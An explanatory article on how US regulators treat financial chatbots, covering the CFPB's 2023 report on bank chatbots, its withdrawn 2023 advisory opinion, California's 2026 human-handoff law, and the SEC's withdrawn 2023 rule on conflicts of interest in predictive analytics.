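# US financial regulators on chatbot harms: the CFPB's 2023 report and the SEC's withdrawn rule on predictive data analytics

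## Which agencies oversee financial chatbots, and what did the law already require in 2023?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal consumer finance law, including the rules on bank accounts, cards, loans and debt collection. In June 2023 it published a research report on bank chatbots that give wrong answers or keep customers from human help. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities markets, broker-dealers and investment advisers. In July 2023 it proposed a rule to stop firms from using predictive technology, such as chatbots, to put their own interests ahead of investors'. The CFPB report created no legal duties, and the SEC withdrew its proposal in June 2025. Financial chatbots therefore stayed under the laws that already covered them, most of which Congress and the agencies had written with human staff in mind.

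### One customer, two regulators

Different agencies oversee bank and brokerage chatbots, even when the chatbots look alike and come from the same vendor, because Congress divided oversight by product and type of firm rather than by technology. For example, when a customer asks her bank's chatbot about a $60 card charge she does not recognize, different agencies are responsible than when she asks her brokerage's chatbot whether a certain fund would suit her retirement savings.

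The card charge falls under the CFPB's authority. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and made it responsible for most federal consumer finance law. It covers banks, mortgage servicers, debt collectors and credit reporting companies. Banking regulators do most of the examining and enforcing for banks with assets of $10 billion or less, but the CFPB's rules still apply to them.

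The SEC oversees the fund, and the type of firm matters here too. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or for itself, and often earns money on each transaction. An investment adviser is paid to give advice about securities, commonly with a percentage of the assets it manages. Many companies are both. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces conduct rules under the SEC's oversight. The Dodd-Frank Act keeps the CFPB from enforcing its consumer law against SEC-registered firms when they act in that capacity. A financial group that runs one chatbot across checking and brokerage accounts has to satisfy both agencies, and which one applies can change from one reply to the next.

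### Preset replies and predicted text

The CFPB's June report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, divided chatbots by how they produce a reply. A rule-based chatbot picks from answers that people wrote in advance. It leads the user through a menu or decision tree, or looks for keywords in what she types. With the card charge, "dispute" might open the right form, while "I never bought this" might match nothing and return a link to a page of frequently asked questions. A rule-based chatbot can give useless or outdated answers, but it cannot make up a fee. Customers cannot easily tell whether a chatbot is rule-based. For example, U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, launched in 2020, took spoken questions but ran on simple rules.

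The other main kind of chatbot writes its replies with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The model starts from the customer's question and any instructions or documents the bank has attached. It computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Nothing in this process checks the reply against the bank's records. Training favours likely text, and true statements are often likely, so these systems are right much of the time. They go wrong when the usual answer isn't the right one. If most of the cards in the training text charge 3% on foreign purchases, the model may give 3% for a card that charges nothing, in wording as confident as that of a correct reply.

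The CFPB wrote that the statistical methods behind LLMs are "not well-positioned to distinguish between factually correct and incorrect data", and that the models can repeat misinformation from their training text. True statements about other banks in that text can also lead to a false answer. The CFPB was describing the models of early 2023. Newer ones make fewer errors, and a bank can have the software fetch the account record or fee schedule before drafting an answer. This reduces errors further, but the model can still misstate the fetched information.

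The SEC's July 2023 proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, distinguished chatbots by purpose. It excluded those that reset passwords or give branch hours and covered those that answer questions about whether to buy a security. This differs from dividing chatbots by technology, since an LLM can reset passwords and a decision tree can promote a fund.

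### What each kind of document can do

If an agency says every bank should let chatbot users reach a human, the legal force of that statement depends on the kind of document it appears in.

The CFPB called its 2023 chatbot report an "issue spotlight" and stated in an endnote that it is "not intended to impose any obligations or define any rights". The CFPB did not offer the report as an interpretation of existing law, but in the same note it reminded firms that they may be liable under that law when their chatbots fail. The bureau could therefore sue a bank over conduct the report describes, but not for ignoring the report.

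In guidance, an agency or its staff explains how it reads a law already in force. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that weak data security can violate the existing ban on unfair practices. Firms' lawyers use guidance to predict enforcement, but courts decide what the statute means, and an agency can usually issue or drop guidance without consulting the public. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) opens with a notice that the staff's answers have "no legal force or effect".

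A proposed rule binds nobody, though its definitions, numbered duties and cost estimates can make it look like law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on federal rulemaking, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to the significant ones before adopting a final rule. A final rule has the force of law, and the agency can penalize firms for breaking it. To repeal it, the agency's later leaders generally have to go through notice and comment again, though a court can also strike it down.

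The SEC published a draft of Regulation Best Interest, its conduct rule for brokers, in May 2018, adopted the rule in June 2019 and required compliance from 30 June 2020. In the draft release, the SEC said that a broker's own interest could not be the "predominant motivating factor" behind a recommendation. It dropped that language before adoption, after commenters complained that it turned the test into an inquiry into intent.

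The 2023 proposal never became a final rule, and a proposal is much easier to withdraw than a rule. Swan and Appelman (2025), in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, told clients of the law firm Paul Hastings that the SEC would now have to start over with a new draft and comment period. The SEC's withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), confusingly appears on the agency's website under the heading "Final Rule".

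### The ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices

The broadest duty the CFPB enforces is the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices, which covers a chatbot's replies as well as a clerk's. Each of the three terms has its own legal test, and conduct that meets any one test is illegal.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose the chatbot repeatedly fails to help the customer with the card charge, and as a result she misses a payment and owes a late fee. One fee is small, but small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. It is harder to decide whether she could reasonably have avoided the fee. The CFPB observed that customers discover how little a chatbot can do only when they have a problem,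 after they have chosen the bank. The bank would reply that the chatbot gives other customers instant answers at any hour and that she could have phoned instead, though much would depend on whether anyone answered the phone.

Congress did not define "deceptive", and the CFPB uses a test that the Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer protection agency, set out in 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, if her understanding of it is reasonable in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what she does. Nobody has to prove intent, so deception is the natural charge when a chatbot gives a fluent but false answer. If a customer stops pursuing her money because a chatbot's reply falsely stated that the bank had opened a dispute, the bank would gain little by showing that it didn't intend to mislead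 her.

"Abusive" is the newest of the three and covers two kinds of conduct. A firm may not materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. It also may not take unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions, her inability to protect her own interests, or her reasonable reliance on the firm to act for her. Inability to protect oneself seems the most likely ground in a chatbot case. As the CFPB noted, people have little or no choice of mortgage servicer or credit reporting company, so they cannot respond to bad service by switching. A servicer that saved money by giving borrowers no way past a chatbot would be a plausible target, though both sides could argue at length over whether the advantage it took was "unreasonable".

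Narrower laws set deadlines that apply whatever technology the bank uses. If the $60 came out of a bank account by debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally gives the bank ten business days from the customer's notice to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. She can give notice orally, and a chat message that identifies the error may well count too, even if the chatbot doesn't recognize it as a dispute. Customers are unlikely to know that the Truth in Lending Act has a stricter rule for credit cards. It requires written notice to the address the card issuer has designated, so a message to a chatbot might not count.

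### Fraud, loyalty and best interest

When it announced its proposal, the SEC (2023) presented the new rules as "building off existing legal standards". Among the many existing standards, the antifraud provisions forbid material misstatements and misleading omissions in securities dealings, whether a person or a chatbot makes them. Under Rule 10b-5, the best-known provision, the SEC has to show that a firm intended to deceive or was reckless. Two of the three parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales, require only negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). If a brokerage's chatbot invents a fund's fee, the firm's liability may therefore depend on how carefully it tested the software before customers used it.

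Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship. Care means that the adviser must reasonably understand what a client wants to achieve and give advice that is in her best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations describes this as an objective evaluation based on the facts at the time of the advice, so a later loss does not by itself prove a breach. Loyalty means that the adviser may not put its own interest ahead of the client's. It must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

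Regulators had already applied these duties to automated advice. In June 2022 Charles Schwab settled a case about its "no fee" robo-adviser, a service that builds portfolios by algorithm. According to the SEC, the company advertised a disciplined method of choosing investments but had preset the share held in cash at levels that guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. Holding that much cash could cost clients money in a rising market. The SEC mainly objected that Schwab had not disclosed this conflict of interest. Existing law covered the software, but it often lets advisers keep conflicts that they properly disclose.

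Brokers have no general fiduciary duty under federal securities law, but Regulation Best Interest requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest, without putting their own first, when they recommend a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account. To comply, a broker must disclose the material facts about the relationship and its conflicts, use reasonable care, keep policies for dealing with conflicts, and maintain a compliance system. Customers cannot waive these protections. A broker may still recommend a fund that costs the customer more or pays the broker more, provided the broker meets all four obligations.

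### When a chatbot's reply counts as a recommendation

The duties in Regulation Best Interest apply only when a broker makes a recommendation, a term the SEC declined to define. The SEC kept a test that depends on the facts of each case, including whether a communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors the message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. The rule does not apply to trades that customers choose for themselves, and it creates no general duty to monitor an account afterwards.

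If the brokerage's chatbot tells the customer who asked about the fund that someone with her age and savings should move $5,000 into it, that is very probably a recommendation, even if no human is involved. Listing the fund's fees and past returns probably is not. For example, the SEC staff's answers treat general talk about retirement planning as education, as long as nobody suggests particular securities to buy or sell.

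Much of what a trading app sends lies between these two. The SEC gave research pages and customized news alerts as examples of interactions that people in the field have generally not viewed as recommendations. A badge for frequent trading may not name a security. Yet each of these can change what a customer does, and the SEC's staff had seen firms analyse which features were best at influencing retail investors. Brokers were still subject to the antifraud rules and to FINRA's requirements that they deal fairly and keep communications balanced. Those rules are most effective against misleading messages and much harder to use against a true message timed to make a customer trade more often than is good for her. An investment adviser who sent a client the same message would have been subject to a fiduciary duty, so the gap was mostly in the rules for brokers.

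The SEC's proposal grew out of this gap. In January 2021, small investors using trading apps rushed to buy shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, and Congress held hearings that touched on the apps' game-like features. That August, the SEC asked for public comment on what it called "digital engagement practices", design features meant to engage retail investors. Its examples came to include chatbots, as well as leaderboards, prizes and celebrations for trading.

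The commission received over 2,300 responses, some of them through a short online form for ordinary investors. Because respondents chose to write in, the number reflects interest and is little evidence of how common any harm was. In the more useful letters, respondents disagreed about the law. According to the SEC, the Pace Investor Rights Clinic, at a university, believed that novice investors took push notifications and lists of top-moving stocks for advice. State securities regulators asked for guidance on when such messages become recommendations. Robinhood, the trading app, argued that investors can cope with conflicts of interest if firms disclose them, and that the SEC had said Regulation Best Interest does not apply to a self-directed model like Robinhood's.

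Robinhood had a good point about the text of the 2019 rule, but a message from a self-directed app can still be a recommendation, because the test applies to the communication, regardless of the firm's business model. The SEC could therefore have explained the old test more fully, as some commenters had asked. Instead, it proposed a rule that would apply to brokers' prompts and chatbot replies whether or not they were recommendations.

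## What did the CFPB find about bank chatbots, and what became of its warning?

The CFPB published its chatbot report on 6 June 2023. It concluded that chatbots could handle basic requests but became less useful as problems grew more complex, and that some customers lost time and money as a result. Its evidence showed that these failures happen, but not how often. Over the next three years, the bureau issued a legal interpretation based on part of the report, withdrew it under new leadership, and stopped publishing the kind of customer complaints the report relied on.

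### How many people used bank chatbots

The ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots by 2023. The CFPB estimated that over 98 million people, about 37% of the population, had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and it cited a projection of 110.9 million by 2026. The figures came from Insider Intelligence, a market research firm. The 37% must be a share of adults, since 98 million was closer to 30% of all Americans. Bank of America reported that nearly 32 million customers had used its chatbot, Erica, in more than a billion interactions by October 2022.

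Lower cost was a large part of chatbots' appeal to banks. The CFPB wrote that chatbots save companies about $0.70 per interaction compared with human agents, or $8 billion a year. It used the present tense, but its source was a July 2017 forecast of savings by 2022 from Juniper Research, another market research firm, which is weak evidence of what banks saved. The incentive hardly depends on the exact figure, though, because software almost always costs less than paying a person to answer a routine question.

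Much of the industry still used rule-based chatbots and was only starting to adopt LLMs. In October 2022 Wells Fargo announced a chatbot that would use Google's LLMs to process customers' messages. In March 2023 Morgan Stanley said it was testing OpenAI's GPT-4 as an aid for its financial advisers, who would still talk to clients themselves.

### Dead ends, wrong answers and stolen data

A chatbot may miss a dispute if the customer phrases it in unexpected words. It may also recognize a dispute but fail to help, for example by repeating the account record that the customer says is wrong. The CFPB thought such rigid software would be especially hard on people with limited English.

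The bureau uses the term "doom loop" for an exchange that repeats unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a human. One person who received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe could not reach anyone by phone, and the online chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. A credit card customer whose payment was due that day expected a late fee and wrote that the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles." Someone else spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a frozen credit report that was holding up a mortgage refinancing, while the company's automated system kept stating that the report was not frozen.

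The CFPB suggested that some firms might deliberately keep customers from reaching human staff, because software may be less likely than a person to waive a fee. That is plausible, but the only source it cited for this was a ProPublica article about an algorithm that sets apartment rents.

The CFPB also worried about wrong answers, because a customer who gets false information about a payment or a product may owe a fee, choose a worse loan or eventually default. On security, it pointed out that frustrated people type personal details into chat windows, and that criminals can steal the chat logs or build fake chatbots to collect the same details. In 2018 hackers inserted malicious code into a chatbot on Ticketmaster UK's payments page, in an attack that affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. The chatbot came from an outside vendor, as many banks' chatbots do, but the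 CFPB gave no example of a similar attack on a bank.

### An unauthorized debit that the chatbot misses

A missed dispute has the clearest legal consequences of these failures, because federal law sets deadlines that start when the customer gives notice. Suppose a customer finds on Monday, 2 March 2026, that a company she has never dealt with has electronically taken $400 from her checking account. She types "I didn't authorize this $400 payment" into her bank's app. The chatbot matches the word "payment" to a help page about paying bills, and her message never reaches the staff who investigate disputes.

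Under Regulation E, the rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank's ten business days to investigate would end on 16 March. The 45-day limit, which America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* quotes from the rule, would end on 16 April, but it applies only if the bank provisionally credits her account. (For some transfers, including debit card purchases in shops, it is 90 days.)

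The bank must provide the provisional credit within the first ten business days. It may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized and has met related conditions, according to *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks. She would therefore have at least $350 to spend while she waited. If the bank confirms the error, it has one business day under the statute to correct it.

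If the chatbot did not record the customer's notice, the bank does none of this. By 17 March she is still missing $400, and she may also owe fees if her rent payment bounces. By then the bank has very probably broken the law, even if it refunds her later, because it had her notice and neither finished an investigation nor credited her account in time.

The bank's best defence would be that her message was not a notice of error. Regulation E asks for enough information to identify the customer and her account, which her login provides, and to show why she believes there is an error, which her message does. Other messages are harder to classify. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the official commentary on the rule, a customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through, without asserting an error, does not start the error resolution process, but one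 who asks for clarification to find out whether there has been an error does. "Has my electricity payment gone out?" therefore does not start the process, while "What is this $400 payment? I don't recognize it" probably does. A chatbot that looks for the word "payment" would treat the two alike.

Banks also miss these deadlines when no chatbot is involved. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* lists the error resolution requirements among the top violations Federal Reserve examiners found that year. Examiners have seen banks give provisional credit late or not at all. A chatbot adds another place where a notice can get lost, and it can lose the notice of every customer who uses the same phrase.

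### How strong the evidence was

The complaint in the CFPB's report that most resembles this example came from a customer in January 2023, who wrote that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and give conditional credit within 48 hours, and had done neither. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the customer blamed a series of "chat agents", who may well have been people.

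The CFPB quoted eight complaints, the earliest from June 2020. Most describe chatbots that couldn't help or didn't work, such as one that only repeated the bank's FAQ page and another that froze on its typing screen. Seven of the eight predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none clearly describes an LLM making up an answer.

The bureau relied on tests of general-purpose chatbots for evidence that LLMs state falsehoods. It cited an early 2023 comparison of ChatGPT, Meta's BlenderBot and Google's LaMDA by Daniel O'Leary of the University of Southern California, a *Washington Post* columnist's trial of Google's Bard, and a paper on chatbots in medicine. These showed that the models of the time often produced false statements, some of which users could not detect. None tested a bank's chatbot, which might have had the bank's own fee schedule to work from. The tests are now of historical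 interest because newer models have long since replaced all four models.

The CFPB gave no error rate for any bank's chatbot, but it cited a survey in which 80% of people who had dealt with a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% then needed a human. The survey came from a *Forbes* article about customer service during the holidays, so it is weak evidence about banks.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that the technology "definitely still makes mistakes", a remark the CFPB quoted. By July 2025 he had told a Federal Reserve official that AI customer service "does not make mistakes", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). Models improved a great deal between the two remarks, but the second is a sweeping claim from someone who sells them. A bank's results also depend on which records its chatbot can read and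 what the bank lets it do. Even a model that answers every finance question correctly could not open a dispute for the customer with the missing $400 if nobody had connected it to the bank's dispute system.

Complaints are still useful as an early warning. A bank may count a chat as resolved when the customer has given up, but a complaint can describe what went wrong, and an examiner can use a few similar ones to decide where to look. Jacobs (2026), a data reporter at ProPublica, wrote in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that people's raw frustration, in their own words, often points to larger trends. Complaints cannot show how common a problem is, because satisfied customers have no reason to write and many dissatisfied ones never do.

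The banks' main reply is that chatbots answer immediately and at any hour, and the CFPB largely accepted this for simple requests. Eight complaints are consistent with a service that works well for nearly everyone, but also with a lot of harm. If one in every 100,000 of Erica's billion interactions had ended in a missed dispute, the total would have been 10,000. Fast answers help someone checking her balance but not someone who has lost $400, and a bank can serve both by passing the second customer to a human.

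Customers seem to prefer talking to a human if the wait is short. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, which the California committee cited, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only slightly more than a quarter of those people would have waited longer than five minutes.

### From research report to legal interpretation

The CFPB began with modest advice, telling banks in a June 2023 press release not to rely mainly on chatbots when the chatbots clearly could not meet customers' needs.

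The CFPB went further that October and issued an advisory opinion on section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The section requires banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets to comply "in a timely manner" with customers' requests for information about their accounts. It had been in force since July 2011, but the CFPB had never brought an enforcement action under it.

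The bureau now read "comply" to mean that the answer must be complete and accurate. If a customer asked about her monthly maintenance fee and the bank gave the wrong amount, it would violate the section, because it had the right amount in its records. The same would apply if a chatbot gave the answer. Citing its own chatbot report, the bureau added that a bank might also violate the section, depending on the facts, by making customers use a chatbot that did not understand their requests.

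This was in some ways a stronger tool than the general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, because the bureau would not have to prove that a wrong answer had caused substantial injury or was likely to affect the customer's decisions. But it covered only information about the customer's own account, such as balances, fees and past transactions, not general questions about mortgages. Banks could choose how to respond, so a bank whose chatbot worked did not have to offer a human. A court might also have hesitated to read the word "comply" as making every wrong reply a breach.

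In August 2024 the Biden administration announced a plan for rules against doom loops, and the president said that consumers "should be able to talk to real people". No rule followed. In 2025 two senators proposed a bill that would make call centres disclose whether an agent is an AI and transfer customers to a US call centre on request. As of June 2026, the California committee described the federal efforts as unsuccessful.

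### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

On 12 May 2025 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director under President Trump, withdrew 67 guidance documents. The list in the Federal Register (2025) includes the October 2023 opinion but not the chatbot report, which the bureau had never presented as an interpretation of the law. It also includes the 2022 circular on data security, which the report had cited for banks' duty to protect personal information.

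Vought argued that the bureau should issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. He added that the bureau needed less guidance because it was cutting its enforcement back to what the statutes require. In a footnote, he criticized the October 2023 opinion in particular for stating that fees for account information probably break the law, when section 1034(c) never mentions fees. That objection is reasonable for the passage on fees but much weaker for the passages on chatbots, because it is hard to see how a bank complies with a request for information by giving the wrong information.

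Section 1034(c) remains in force, so a large bank whose chatbot misstates a customer's fee may still be breaking the law. Lawyers can also still use the withdrawn documents in litigation, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explained in NCLC (2025). But the bureau has said it will give low priority to conduct that departs from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general can enforce the Dodd-Frank Act in the bureau's place, but they generally can't enforce the act's own provisions against national banks, which include most of the largest banks.

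### More complaints, and fewer to read

The CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and over 6.6 million in 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025*, 2026). Chatbots probably had little to do with the increase, because credit reporting accounted for about 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88% (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). The remaining complaints, roughly 800,000, covered everything else, including bank accounts, credit cards and debt collection.

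The bureau blamed much of the volume on abuse. It described the system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), and proposed to cut its complaint-handling staff by 40% from its early 2025 level. But according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau sent about 6 million of the 2025 complaints to companies, and in about 5.4 million cases the company confirmed that the person was a customer and closed the complaint with an explanation or relief. Most of the complaints therefore came in the names of real customers, though a real customer can still make a false claim.

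In August 2026 the bureau stopped publishing complaint narratives, the accounts that customers write in their own words. For over a decade, customers could choose to have theirs appear in a public database. The CFPB said that the narratives are unverified, present only one side and give a "less-than-representative sample", and that publishing them needlessly harms companies' reputations. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the bureau who helped design the database, called the database and its narratives "the earliest warning system we have" in a statement from Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group.

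The bureau is right about the limits of narratives, which also apply to its 2023 report. But the report linked to all eight of its complaints in the public database, so anyone could check the quotations and search for more. The bureau still collects narratives and shares complaint information with other agencies, and it has moved the older narratives to its online reading room for freedom of information requests. Its staff could repeat the 2023 exercise with new complaints, but outsiders would find that much harder because a doom loop shows up mainly in what the customer writes.

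### California's right to reach a human

California has since made access to a human a legal requirement. Its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue and does not exempt banks.

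The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, forbids these businesses from passing off a customer service chatbot as human. They must also give California customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. A business meets the "good faith" standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply. Only public prosecutors can sue, and penalties are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

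The California Bankers Association opposed the bill. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote on behalf of a business coalition that the bill would impose significant costs and affect the quality of customer service. Legislators softened the bill, an early version of which gave businesses five minutes to provide a human, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

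Starting in January, state law will let a Californian with an unauthorized $400 debit ask for a person as soon as the chatbot sends her to the wrong help page. This should help with doom loops if she realizes that the chatbot has failed. If she gets a false confirmation that it has opened a dispute, she has no reason to ask for a person, and the law sets no accuracy standard for chatbot answers. The law also exempts credit reporting companies, so it would not help the person with the frozen credit report.

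## What worried Gary Gensler, and what would the SEC's rule have required of a chatbot?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, worried that AI could help firms exploit investors, help criminals deceive them, and make markets less stable. The rule the SEC proposed in July 2023 dealt mainly with firms exploiting investors. A broker or adviser would have had to check whether its chatbot steered customers towards whatever paid the firm. If it did, the firm would have had to remove the steering or cancel out its effect, not just tell customers about it.

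### Gensler's worries about AI

Gensler studied AI before he joined the SEC, and in 2020 he co-wrote a paper at MIT on deep learning and financial stability. Gensler (2023) set out his concerns in *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club* on 17 July 2023, nine days before the SEC proposed the rule. He was speaking for himself rather than for the commission. He began with "narrowcasting". AI models can predict how each person will respond to a message, product or price, so a firm can cheaply treat every customer differently and find out the most each would pay.

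In finance, Gensler was most concerned about what the software optimizes for. If a broker's system weighs the broker's revenue as well as the customer's interest, it may send messages that raise revenue at the customer's expense. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech at Yale Law School, Gensler (2024) recalled that his mother dressed him in green and his twin brother in red, and he thought he might now react less favourably to green prompts. A trading app that detected this could switch to another colour, and he asked whether it would do so to improve his decisions or the firm's profits.

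Gensler also worried that fraudsters could use AI to tailor a deception to each victim. In July 2023 a false rumour that he had resigned spread online, apparently from AI-generated text on a website. At Yale he warned against "AI washing", in which firms make false claims about their use of AI. He expected thousands of financial firms to build on a handful of AI models. Firms that get the same signal from the same model may all buy or sell at once, and he thought AI might well play a central part in a future financial crisis.

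The proposed rule directly addressed only the conflicts of interest. Gensler pointed out that fraud and false claims about AI were already illegal. He thought the danger to financial stability would need new system-wide policies, which the rule did not include. It would have made each firm check its own software against its own customers' interests, but many brokers could have passed that check and still told their customers to sell the same shares on the same day.

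### An invented example: the firm's own fund

Suppose a customer asks her brokerage's chatbot where to invest $10,000. It suggests the firm's own index fund, which charges 0.60% a year, though the brokerage also sells an equivalent fund from another company that charges 0.05%. She pays about $60 in fees in the first year instead of $5. If both funds earned 6% a year before fees, she would have about $3,300 less after 20 years than if she had bought the other fund.

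She might never notice losing $55, but if the chatbot steers 100,000 customers like her the same way, together they lose $5.5 million in the first year. The SEC feared that small losses would multiply like this. It described an algorithm that drifts towards investments more profitable to the firm, or learns from data biased towards them, and then spreads its advice through a chatbot, phone notifications and a robo-adviser. A human broker can have the same bias but talks to far fewer people.

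### Which chatbots the rule would have covered

The rule would have applied when a broker-dealer or an SEC-registered investment adviser used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC had AI in mind, including LLMs, but the definition also covered a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to suggest how a client should divide her savings. It excluded tools that only provide information, such as a web page showing an account balance.

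The proposed rule would have counted almost any contact with an investor as an "investor interaction," along with trading in a client's account for her. It would have applied even if the software did not deal with the investor directly, as when a human broker emailed a client an idea from an AI tool. It would also have covered research pages and customized news alerts, even where they were not recommendations.

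The rule would have covered a chatbot that answered questions about whether to buy an investment, but not one that only handled customer service, such as giving balances, handling disputes over fraudulent account activity or passing customers to the right department. A brokerage chatbot that lost track of a customer's fraud dispute, as a bank's chatbot might, would not have broken this rule.

The exclusion for customer service covered only interactions "solely" for clerical or administrative support. If one chatbot both reset passwords and discussed investments, the firm would have had to consider all its functions when looking for conflicts. An LLM chatbot would have been hard to keep outside the rule, because customers can ask it anything. To exclude it, the firm would have had to stop it from answering investment questions and check that the restriction worked.

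The SEC also considered a hypothetical firm that programmed a chatbot to solicit only people whose online data showed that they gambled heavily, because such people might buy risky investments that earned the firm more. That could also be a conflict of interest, even if the chatbot's messages were accurate.

### What counted as a conflict of interest

Under the proposal, a conflict existed whenever a covered technology took into account any interest of the firm or its staff, to any degree. If the brokerage's revenue was one of a thousand inputs to its chatbot, the firm would have had a conflict even if that input never changed a reply. The SEC argued that firms should have to check every input because nobody can tell without checking whether one among thousands matters.

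The proposed rule also covered indirect interests. A firm may profit when customers trade more often or open margin accounts, which let them borrow money to invest, so software that encouraged either would have created a conflict of interest. The SEC was unsure how broadly to apply the rule and asked the public whether to exempt software that draws on very large datasets, such as a model trained on all the books in English.

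The firm would have had to decide, from the facts of each case, whether a conflict put its own interest ahead of the investor's, and fix only those that did. In one of the SEC's examples, software tells customers to "hold steady" when markets are volatile, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of money on which the firm earns fees. The trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, so there is a conflict. But if the message mainly keeps people from overreacting to a short-term fall, the firm could reasonably leave it unchanged. The brokerage with the 0.60% fund could not justify its conflict this way, because its customer gets nothing for the extra $55.

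### Testing a chatbot that nobody can fully explain

Firms would have had to test each covered technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that. The SEC did not prescribe a method or a timetable. For a simple spreadsheet, someone could read the formulas to see whether any favoured the firm. For more complex software, the SEC suggested reviewing the code and data, or using A/B testing, which compares two versions of the system that differ in one respect.

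The brokerage could, for example, ask its chatbot the same 1,000 questions with and without information about which funds the firm owns. If the 0.60% fund came up 400 times with that information and 50 times without it, the chatbot would be favouring the firm. One test would not be enough, because a model's results can drift when it meets data unlike its training data, or when constant optimization magnifies a small bias.

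The rule would have been hardest to apply to LLMs. The SEC acknowledged that an LLM may draw on millions of data points, perhaps from the entire internet, and that a firm licensing one may not see its code. It wrote that this lack of visibility "would not absolve" the firm of responsibility. A firm that could not identify all the conflicts in a model probably could not have used it with investors without changes. The firm could have restricted what the model did, or added "explainability" features to show why the model reached a result. If the firm still could not tell whether the model put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests, it was generally expected to assume that the model did and fix the conflict.

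The SEC was probably too hopeful about explainability. An LLM that has recommended a fund can give a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. The SEC seems to have had doubts too, since it asked the public whether firms could build explainability features. A/B testing is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works, but it only shows the effect of things the tester can change. The brokerage can test what happens when it hides its list of in-house funds from the chatbot, but not what would happen without its old marketing, which it can't remove from the text another company used to train the model.

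### Removing the conflict or its effect

A firm that found its chatbot putting the firm's interest ahead of the investor's would have had to "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" the conflict. The brokerage could have eliminated it by removing the data that identifies its own funds, or neutralized it by keeping the data but weighting the customer's costs so heavily that the firm's revenue never changed the answer. Either method would have been enough only if the chatbot no longer put the firm's interest first. The brokerage could still have sold its 0.60% fund, but the chatbot could not have favoured that fund for the revenue it brought the firm.

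Firms could also have neutralized a conflict by having trained staff check the software's output before passing it on to investors. But the SEC did not expect staff to be able to step in when software deals with investors directly, so this option would have helped a human adviser using an AI tool much more than a firm with a customer-facing chatbot.

The firm would have had to fix any conflict it found in testing before launching the chatbot, and to act "promptly" if it found one later. It would also have been responsible for conflicts it reasonably should have found. The SEC made an exception for the firm's interest in winning new customers, so a chatbot could have encouraged people to open an ordinary account, but it could not have pushed them towards options or margin trading for the firm's benefit.

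Firms would also have needed written policies describing how they looked for conflicts, decided which ones put the firm first, and fixed them, along with the main features of each covered technology. They would have had to review these policies at least once a year and keep six types of record, for at least six years at brokers and five at advisers. A firm without adequate policies would have broken the rule even if no customer had lost money.

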